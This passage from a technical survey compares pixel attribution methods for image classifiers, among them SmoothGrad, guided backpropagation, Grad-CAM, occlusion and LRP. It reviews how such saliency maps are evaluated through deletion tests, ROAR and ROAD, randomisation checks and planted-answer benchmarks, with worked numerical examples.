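Smilkov and colleagues got good results when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. It helped most when the object had a uniform background. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

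They judged these results by eye, and they call their explanation for the noise a conjecture. A smoother map could better summarise how the network behaves around the photograph, but it could also hide small details that the network uses.

The added noise can push pixel values outside the valid range, which never happens in real images. If white is 1 and σ is 0.1, a pixel with a value of 0.95 exceeds the limit in about 31% of copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples and reports a proportion as high as 12.6%. A variant called NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead, and FusionGrad, according to *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad.

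### Three ways back through a ReLU

Other researchers tried to get cleaner maps by changing the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image activated a particular unit. The deconvnet starts from that unit's output, sets all other outputs in the layer to zero and works back to the pixels. In each layer, it returns pooled values to the positions of the original maxima, sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters flipped horizontally and vertically.

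These pictures can show what several photographs have in common. The nine image patches that most strongly activated one feature map in the fifth layer seemed unrelated, but the deconvnet showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. The pictures also revealed faults in the first two layers of an earlier classifier. Zeiler and Fergus fixed these by using smaller filters placed closer together, which also improved accuracy.

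Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet does almost the same calculation as ordinary backpropagation. Both return values to the maxima at pooling layers and apply flipped filters at convolutional layers. They differ only at ReLU units. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) then combined the two treatments of ReLU units in guided backpropagation.

Let z be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The three methods use these rules:

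- The plain gradient passes R on if z is positive.
- The deconvnet passes R on if R is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on if both z and R are positive.

Otherwise, each method passes on 0. For three ReLU units, the results might be:

| Unit | z (forward) | R (backward) | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
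| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one pixel feeds all three units with a weight of 1, the plain gradient gives it −1, the deconvnet 5 and guided backpropagation 1. Only the plain gradient has the right sign, since brightening the pixel slightly would lower the score. The deconvnet's 5 comes mostly from unit 2, which is off and has no effect on this image's score. Guided backpropagation leaves out unit 2, but it also leaves out unit 1's evidence against the class. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

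Guided backpropagation gives a pixel a positive score only if at least one path leads from it to the output through active units and positive derivatives. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which used a variant of the method, notes that its maps have many more zeros than ordinary gradient maps. These zeros make the maps look clean.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network without pooling layers. The deconvnet had no recorded maxima to use in that network, and its pictures of the higher layers showed no recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures. Guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet in a network trained with max pooling, so the missing pooling wasn't the only reason for its advantage.

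A sharp map may still reveal little about the chosen class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for the two classes. LRP's positive-only rule, which also discards negative contributions, has the same weakness. Smilkov and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation was the worst of the methods they compared at separating two objects, although it often gave the sharpest maps.

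### Grad-CAM and the convolutional gradient

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its feature maps respond to complex features, such as parts of objects, but still record where those features are.

First, the method calculates the derivative of the class score with respect to every position in every feature map. It then averages the derivatives over the Z positions in each map to get the map's weight:

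α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

Here A^k_ij is the output of feature map k at position (i, j). Next, it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero:

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

The convolutional gradient of Lo and colleagues also reduces a map's gradients to one number, but it uses the norm instead of the mean. Take three feature maps with four positions each:

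| Map | Gradients | Mean | Norm | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 0, 3, 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 2, 4, 0 |
| C | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3, 0, 1, 0 |

A and C tie for the largest norm, and B has the smallest. Grad-CAM gives A zero weight and counts C against the class. The weighted sum at the four positions is −3, 1, 1 and 0, so the final heatmap is 0, 1, 1 and 0, with only B contributing positively.

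Grad-CAM misses the effect of map A because it averages the gradients over the positions before multiplying by the activations. Gradient times activation, summed over the positions, gives an estimate that removing A would lower the score by 6, compared with 3 for B. The norm shows that the score is sensitive to A, but not in which direction.

The two measures agree better in networks where global average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to its mean and a single linear layer follows. If w_k is the weight from map k's mean to the class score, the gradient is w_k/Z at every position. Grad-CAM's weight for the map is then also w_k/Z, and the norm is |w_k|/√Z, so the two measures rank the maps identically if the sign is ignored. Before negative values are set to zero, the heatmap's values add up to the class score minus the bias. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM),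 worked only for networks with this structure. Grad-CAM extends it to others, such as VGG-16, without retraining them.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested some of these choices by using the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. The error was 59.7% with the standard method and 75.0% without the final ReLU. Taking the absolute value of each gradient before averaging reduced the error slightly, to 58.2%, so keeping the sign gave no advantage here. But most of the photographs contain objects of only one class, so this is a poor test of whether a map distinguishes between classes.

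Reversing the signs of the gradients produces a map of the evidence against a class. In the example with three feature maps, the weights become 0, −0.5 and 1, and the heatmap becomes 3, 0, 0 and 0. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, such a map can show the region whose removal would make the network more confident of "cat".

These maps can help researchers find problems in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. The maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

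Grad-CAM's main limitation is its low resolution. In VGG-16, the heatmap has only 14 × 14 values, so each one covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a network to outline objects, the network missed thin bicycles, perhaps for this reason. Heatmaps from earlier layers are finer but locate objects less well. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation map, which adds fine details such as a cat's stripes. Like guided backpropagation, it discards negative signals.

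### Covering part of the image

Occlusion is ablation applied to pixels instead of units. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the photograph.

They also recorded how the square affected the feature map with the strongest response. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to text on the car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the map responded to people's faces, while the prediction depended on a dog. So the most active map does not always respond to the part of the image that matters most to the prediction.

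An occlusion map depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and found 35 × 35 a good compromise between detail and smoothness. They also compared Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, so both agreed only weakly with the changes measured by occlusion.

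A grey square is also an arbitrary replacement. It adds edges that weren't in the photograph, and it changes a grey object much less than a red one. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, avoid choosing one colour. Their method, prediction difference analysis, fills the covered window with several plausible patterns and averages the resulting probabilities. It then compares the odds of the class before and after:

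WE = log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the original probability, q is the average probability with the window replaced, and WE stands for weight of evidence. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5 and the weight of evidence is about 2.6. A negative value means the window counts against the class.

Using odds avoids a problem with the prediction gradient, which becomes very small when the network is confident. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.990 gives a weight of evidence of 3.3, while an equal fall from 0.600 to 0.591 gives only 0.05.

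The map still depends on the choice of replacement patterns. Copying patches from the same place in other photographs ignores the surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues got more focused maps by using a statistical model to predict each 10 × 10 window from the pixels around it. A window then scores highly only if it matters to the prediction and its contents are hard to guess from its surroundings. A patch of plain blue sky would score low even if the network used it, because the replacement would also be blue.

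In a photograph classified as a cockatoo, the bird's face counted as evidence for the class, while parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the network treated the body as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf. They also compared maps of the class score with maps of the probability. The score maps for three kinds of elephant looked similar because the animals share most of their features. The probability maps differed, and showed that the ears were crucial for telling the three apart.

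The same method can explain a hidden unit by measuring the change in the unit's output instead of the change in the class probability. One feature map in the middle of the network responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. Unlike activation maximisation, the method shows what affects the unit in a particular photograph.

Prediction difference analysis is slow. A 224 × 224 image has 46,225 overlapping windows of 10 × 10 pixels, and testing ten replacements for each takes more than 460,000 forward calculations. On the hardware of the time, one image took from 20 minutes with AlexNet to 70 minutes with VGG-16. Zintgraf and colleagues showed their maps beside gradient saliency maps for 34 random photographs, but they didn't measure how well the two agreed.

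### The pixel methods compared

The table also includes integrated gradients and LRP heatmaps. Resolution is the smallest area that receives its own score, and the number of passes is for one image and one class.

| Method | Quantity measured | Sign | Resolution | Passes needed | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Slope of the class score | Usually dropped | One pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
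| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies | Usually dropped for photographs | One pixel | About 50 forward, 50 backward | No, but needs a noise level |
| Gradient times input | Slope multiplied by pixel value | Kept | One pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward | Zero, implicitly |
| Deconvnet | Modified backward signal | Negative signals removed at each ReLU | One pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
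| Guided backpropagation | Modified gradient | Negative signals removed at each ReLU | One pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Grad-CAM | Activations weighted by each map's mean gradient | Only positive totals kept | One position in a feature map, such as 16 × 16 pixels | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Negative signals removed | One pixel, within coarse regions | 1 forward, 2 backward (1 partial) | No |
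| Integrated gradients | Contribution to the change from a baseline | Kept | One pixel | About 20 to 300 forward and backward | Yes, an image |
| LRP heatmap | Share of the class score | Depends on the rule | One pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward | No separate image |
| Occlusion | Change in output when a square covers part of the image | Kept | The square, such as 35 × 35 pixels | 1 forward, plus 1 for each position | Yes, a fill colour |
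| Prediction difference analysis | Change in log odds when a window's contents are unknown | Kept | Overlapping windows, such as 10 × 10 pixels | 1 forward, plus about 10 for each window | No fixed value, but needs plausible replacements |

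## Which pixel maps hold up when tested on the same network?

No pixel map does best in every test. The plain gradient, the closest pixel counterpart of the prediction gradient, does poorly in most tests that delete pixels. LRP does well in many of these tests, but its developers ran several of them. Grad-CAM does well when a rough location is enough, but does badly when fine detail matters. Integrated gradients can score very well or worse than random, depending on what replaces the deleted pixels and whether the network is retrained.

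### Deleting the highest-ranked regions

Most tests of pixel maps delete pixels, much as ablation removes units. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called pixel flipping. The experimenter replaces pixels with a placeholder value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's output for the class after each step. A faster drop in the output indicates a better ranking.

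Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this approach to compare LRP, the deconvnet and the plain gradient. They took two existing classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and one on MIT Places, a collection of scenes. They tested them on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. In each image, they replaced regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, from the highest-ranked region down, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average fall in the class output f:

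AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} (f(x₀) − f(x_k))

Here L is the number of regions replaced and x_k is the image after k replacements. Suppose the output starts at 10, and replacing one map's top three regions in turn brings it to 6, 5 and 5. The AOPC is (0 + 4 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.5. If replacing another map's top three regions brings it to 9, 7 and 5, that map's AOPC is 2.25. The output ends at 5 in both cases, but the first map scores higher because it ranks the important regions earlier.

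LRP had the highest score on all three datasets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. The deconvnet came second and the gradient third. On SUN397, another collection of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random order.

Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's local slopes are unreliable on the SUN397 images because these differ from the MIT Places photographs used for training. They also point out that a derivative describes a change in one direction, while their test changes a region in an arbitrary way. A gradient map can therefore describe the network's sensitivity correctly and still do badly on the test. The prediction gradient has the same disadvantage when researchers judge it by removing units.

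Several of LRP's developers ran this study. They argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, because the test doesn't use LRP's conservation rule. They also cite how well LRP's heatmaps compress as a point in its favour. On ImageNet, an LRP heatmap averaged 154 KB as a PNG file, compared with 164 KB for the deconvnet and 177 KB for the gradient. But a small file is only evidence that a heatmap is tidy, not that it marks the pixels the network uses.

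### Damage from the replacement itself

A photograph with squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) warns that this mismatch can make comparisons between maps misleading. The network's output might fall because the squares hide useful information or because the altered image is so different from the training images.

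Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because images with pixels removed are unfamiliar to it. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most photographs, and most of the original fall came from the images being unfamiliar to the first network.

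*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that deleting scattered pixels creates isolated pixels, which help lower the network's output in addition to any loss of information. A noisy map could therefore appear accurate partly because deleting its top pixels leaves a speckled image.

One response is to fill the gaps left by deleted pixels more naturally. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by Samek, Montavon and others who worked on LRP, used simple inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from their surroundings. The review compared integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients caused by far the fastest fall at first, but the fall then stalled.

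The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that fool a network. It reports no such effect with occlusion or LRP. A test that stops after a few deletions can therefore rank integrated gradients first, while a longer test may not. The early lead may mean that integrated gradients picks out the pixels that matter most to the prediction, or that it picks out those where a small disturbance is most likely to cause an error.

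### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues used a different test, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, they replaced each map's top pixels with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch. If the new network's accuracy is low, the removed pixels probably contained information that it couldn't get from the rest of the image.

They first checked the method on a linear model and artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though they had deleted only uninformative inputs. With retraining, it stayed the same until they had deleted 75% of the inputs and began to remove the informative ones.

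For the main experiment, they used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They tested 18 kinds of map at five levels of deletion and trained five networks for each combination. They also included two rankings that ignore the network, a random one and one from an edge filter. Here are the accuracies after deleting 90% of the pixels, where a lower value means a better map:

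| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels deleted | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion. The same was true on ImageNet, where random deletion left an accuracy of 63.5% and these three maps left 66.8%, 68.2% and 70.4%. Hooker and colleagues write that the three maps lost to random deletion at every level, but their full results contain small exceptions. For example, with 10% of the pixels deleted on Birdsnap, guided backpropagation left an accuracy of 58.5% and random deletion left 60.1%.

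These results are less damaging to the usual gradient saliency map than they appear, because gradient saliency maps of photographs usually drop the derivative's sign. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, so a pixel with a large negative derivative went to the bottom. When they squared the values to rank pixels by size regardless of sign, all three maps did slightly better than random.

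SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than all the other methods. Like SmoothGrad, both start from the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 0.3 and −0.3 on two noisy copies, and another has 0.1 on both. SmoothGrad gives them scores of 0 and 0.1, so it ranks the second pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 0.09 and 0.01, and VarGrad gives them 0.09 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher. The convolutional gradient of 2015 also squares derivatives before adding them up, but it adds over the positions in a feature map instead of over noisy copies.

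Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain why squaring and averaging work so well together. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to delete whole objects, while the other maps spread their deletions over the image.

### Does retraining test the right network?

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures new networks, so it reveals more about which pixels are informative in the dataset than about the original network. Suppose every photograph of a class contains two marks, one on the left and one on the right, and the original network uses only the left one. A correct map highlights the left mark. After ROAR deletes it, the new network learns to use the right one and remains accurate, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant information. They test the deletion of different fractions of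 the pixels, partly in the hope of detecting when the last copy of the information disappears.

Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or LRP, but two later papers applied ROAR to Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM and the paper's own pruning-based maps clearly outperformed the other methods. Integrated gradients did badly, although they satisfy completeness and other mathematical requirements. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found Grad-CAM among the best. In that paper, deleting the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

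Part of Grad-CAM's success may come from its smoothness. The 2021 paper introduced a more detailed map that did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but about as well after smoothing. Deleting a smooth map's top pixels removes a solid area, whereas deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbours with similar colours, which a new network can use to infer what is missing. ROAR therefore seems to score coarse maps higher, even if a finer map more precisely marks the pixels the network uses.

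### Information in the shape of the deleted area

Another weakness of ROAR is that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that determines whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a grey patch. A new network trained on these images can get the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

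They describe the problem using mutual information, I. Let x′ be the image after deletion, C its class and M the mask, which records the deleted pixels. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a new network can use. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The last term can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to recognise in the image. When every deleted pixel has the same grey value, the mask is obvious, so the last term is close to zero and nearly all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

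Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without the photographs' colours, to find out how much a mask can reveal. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from integrated gradients averaged by SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images.

To make the deletions harder to see, they replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a value of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value before noise is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When several adjacent pixels are missing, the method solves for all their values together.

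This changed the order of the maps. Rong and colleagues compared integrated gradients with versions that combine it with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They deleted pixels from most to least relevant and also in the opposite order, where a good map should preserve accuracy for as long as possible. These were the rankings with retraining:

| Replacement and order of deletion | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
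|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour, most relevant first | Integrated gradients | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |
| Fixed colour, least relevant first | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| Average of neighbours, either order | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version was the worst in one removal order and the best in the other, but it was the best in both with the new replacement method. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had been far ahead in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, came last. The replacement method may not explain the whole reversal, because the datasets also differ, but the success of squared maps in ROAR doesn't carry over to every deletion test.

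Across all eight maps, the rank correlation between the two orders of deletion rose from −0.01 to 0.61. The new replacement also made retraining largely unnecessary. When Rong and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 with a fixed colour and 0.84 with the new replacement. They call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias", and it takes less than 1% of the computing time of ROAR.

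These correlations measure how far the tests agree with one another, so they don't prove that the ranking is correct. Rong and colleagues tested only versions of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so their results don't show where the plain gradient, LRP and Grad-CAM would rank.

### Randomising the network's weights

A map should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputing its maps. They also trained networks on randomly labelled data. A map that hardly changes in either case can't reveal much about what the original network learned.

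*An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) reports that only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports that its maps depended on neither the weights of the later layers nor the labels. This is consistent with the nearly identical maps that guided backpropagation produced for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. LRP's positive-only rule would probably fail too, because its maps gradually lose information about the later layers.

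A recent test supports the result for Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a small convolutional network that recognises plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Randomising the network's classifying layers and the last group of layers before them made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, and they no longer followed the leaf.

However, a map can pass this test without explaining anything. A map of fresh random numbers, for example, would change completely when the weights change. If the experimenter randomises only the later layers, failing the test is not always a fault, because the earlier layers still respond to the image as before and a map that uses their outputs should keep some of its pattern.

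For example, suppose two units in the last unchanged layer have outputs of 10 and 0.1, and each has one outgoing weight, drawn at random between −1 and 1. The first unit still makes the larger contribution to the next layer 99.5% of the time. LRP and gradient times activation account for the outputs, so they should usually rank the first unit higher both before and after randomisation. The plain gradient depends only on the new weights here, so either unit is equally likely to rank higher. It passes the randomisation test more easily because it ignores the outputs, which doesn't make it a better explanation. Binder, one of LRP's developers, and colleagues raised both objections in 2023.

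The test result also depends on whether the maps keep their signs. Suppose a map gives four pixels values of 2, 2, 0 and 0, which become 2, −2, 0 and 0 after randomisation. The correlation between the maps is 0, so the map seems to have changed completely. Without the signs, the maps are identical and the correlation is 1. A gradient map that keeps its signs can therefore pass the test while highlighting the same pixels.

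### Testing maps against a planted answer

Another approach is to create data in which the important region is known, so researchers can check directly whether a map highlights it. FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI do this with artificial images. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used simulated EEG (the brain's electrical activity, measured by electrodes on the scalp) to test 12 methods, none of which they had developed.

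They trained the same type of convolutional ReLU network on three tasks: classifying electrical peaks that differed mainly in timing and sign, bursts of activity in four frequency bands, and signals from the left and right halves of the brain. They added noise at five levels, ranging from about 2 to 200 times the signal's power. Because they had generated the signals, they knew when and where each one occurred.

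For the timing and frequency tasks, they measured the share of a map's total relevance that fell within the planted signal. If the values in a map add up to 10 and those within the signal add up to 7, the score is 0.7. For the left–right task, they compared the map's pattern over the electrodes with the true pattern. They also randomised the weights and labels to see whether each map changed. Their findings for seven of the maps were:

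| Map | Timing | Frequency | Left or right | Change after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Best | Good | Large |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Close to best | Close to best | Good | Large |
| Gradient times input | Close to best | Close to best | Good | Large |
| Plain gradient | Good | Good | Good | Small |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Among the worst | Small |
| Grad-CAM | Among the worst | Poor | Among the best | Large |
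| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Among the worst | Good | Small |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that calculates the weights of the feature maps differently. The study didn't include integrated gradients.

Grad-CAM was poor at timing because pooling had reduced the number of time steps before the last convolutional layer. Stretching its map back to the original length can't restore the lost detail. Grad-CAM was among the best methods at finding the correct side of the head, except when the noise was very strong.

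The plain gradient found the planted signals fairly well but failed the randomisation test, which it had passed in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Both studies used the derivative of the output with respect to the input, so the formula doesn't explain the difference. The type of data and the treatment of signs may play a role. Whatever the cause, a map that passes this test on photographs can fail it on other data.

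LRP and gradient times input gave very similar results. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal attribute this to the fact that LRP's epsilon rule is nearly equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. The two methods' successes are therefore not independent, and the result provides little evidence about other LRP rules.

A planted answer shows where the useful signal is, but not whether the network uses it. At the highest noise level, the network classified frequency bands with only 42% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, so it probably missed much of the signal. An accurate map of what this network uses might therefore not match the planted answer.

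The planted signals were also the only structured activity that distinguished the classes from the background noise, so a map that highlights any noticeable pattern could have done well. *Feature salience* (2026) examines this problem with images that have watermarks or altered brightness. It compares filters that ignore the network with the deconvnet, integrated gradients, LRP (with the epsilon and alpha-beta rules) and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients. It concludes that the maps mainly follow how noticeable a feature is, not how useful it is for the task. A better planted-answer test would therefore include a noticeable feature that is useless for telling the classes apart, which a good map would leave out.

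### How similar are the maps to one another?

Two maps can get similar scores in a test while marking different pixels. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels, the accuracies for the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation differed by at most about five percentage points on any dataset, although the formulas are very different. An image often contains the same information in several places, so different deletions can reduce accuracy by similar amounts.

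Direct comparisons often find little agreement between maps. In Selvaraju and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both agreed only weakly with occlusion. The epsilon rule and gradient times input do agree closely in ReLU networks, but only because they perform nearly the same calculation. Agreement between two maps is therefore useful evidence only if they could reasonably have disagreed.

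Maps of the same prediction can also differ because someone has manipulated them. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that it is possible to change a map without changing the prediction. This can happen because a network's slope can change much faster than its output. For example, take a function of two pixels:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.001 sin(1000x₂)

At x₂ = 0, the derivatives for both pixels are 1, so a gradient map marks them as equally important. If x₂ rises by only 0.00157, the output rises by just 0.001, but the derivative for the second pixel drops to 0 and the map shows only the first pixel.

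It is also possible to manipulate the network instead of the image. Suppose that in all real images the two pixels have the same value, and compare these two networks:

f = x₁
g = x₁ + 10(x₂ − x₁)

On real images, x₂ − x₁ is 0, so both networks give the same output. But the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 for f, and −9 and 10 for g. Someone could change a network's derivatives in this way to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature, and testing its accuracy on real images would not reveal the change.

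*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proposes a correction for manipulated maps that keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which real images vary. In the example, real images vary only by changing both pixels equally. The correction gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both networks, so the manipulation no longer affects the map.

The paper tested the correction on FashionMNIST with pixel flipping, filling the deleted pixels from their surroundings. The corrected versions of the gradient and gradient times input did well. On real photographs, the correction requires estimating the directions in which images vary, so it depends on how good that estimate is.

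### Benchmarks from 2026

The most recent comparisons still favour LRP over the plain gradient, although the choice of rule matters a lot. *Playing the network backward* (2026) introduces a new attribution method and compares it with several older ones. It reports separate LRP settings for locating objects and for reflecting the network's behaviour. These are three of its measures for the older methods:

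| Map | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.072 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 | 0.600 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 0.5 | 0.775 | 5.14 | 0.982 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 2 | 0.699 | 4.91 | 0.967 |
| LRP with the gamma rule, γ = 2 | 0.842 | 4.53 | 0.486 |
| LRP with the gamma rule, γ = 0.5 | 0.834 | 4.43 | 0.584 |

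The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The gradient was worst on all three measures, and LRP with the gamma rule was best.

The middle of the ranking depends on the measure. SmoothGrad did better than the epsilon rule with ε = 2 in the pointing game, but worse in pixel flipping. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improved the epsilon rule's result in pixel flipping but worsened it in the pointing game. A researcher could therefore make either SmoothGrad or LRP look better by choosing the measure and the settings.

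The pointing game also assumes that the network uses the object itself to classify the image. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and lose points.

Gradient times input was one of the best methods in the EEG study, but its equivalent, the basic LRP rule, did little better than a random map in Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 blurring test. The EEG study scored the map at individual points in time, while the blurring test added up the relevance in patches, where positive and negative values can cancel. Gibaru and Nyiri were also testing their own new LRP rules and didn't include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient in that comparison.

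*AgroVisNet* gives current results for Grad-CAM, but compares it only with Grad-CAM++. The test masked everything outside the areas each map highlighted in 200 test images. The network's confidence fell by an average of 41.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++, so Grad-CAM had kept more of what the network needed. *AgroVisNet* suggests that Grad-CAM suits this network because the network combines evidence from the whole leaf instead of relying on a few spots. Grad-CAM++ might do better on a disease that shows up as a few small marks.
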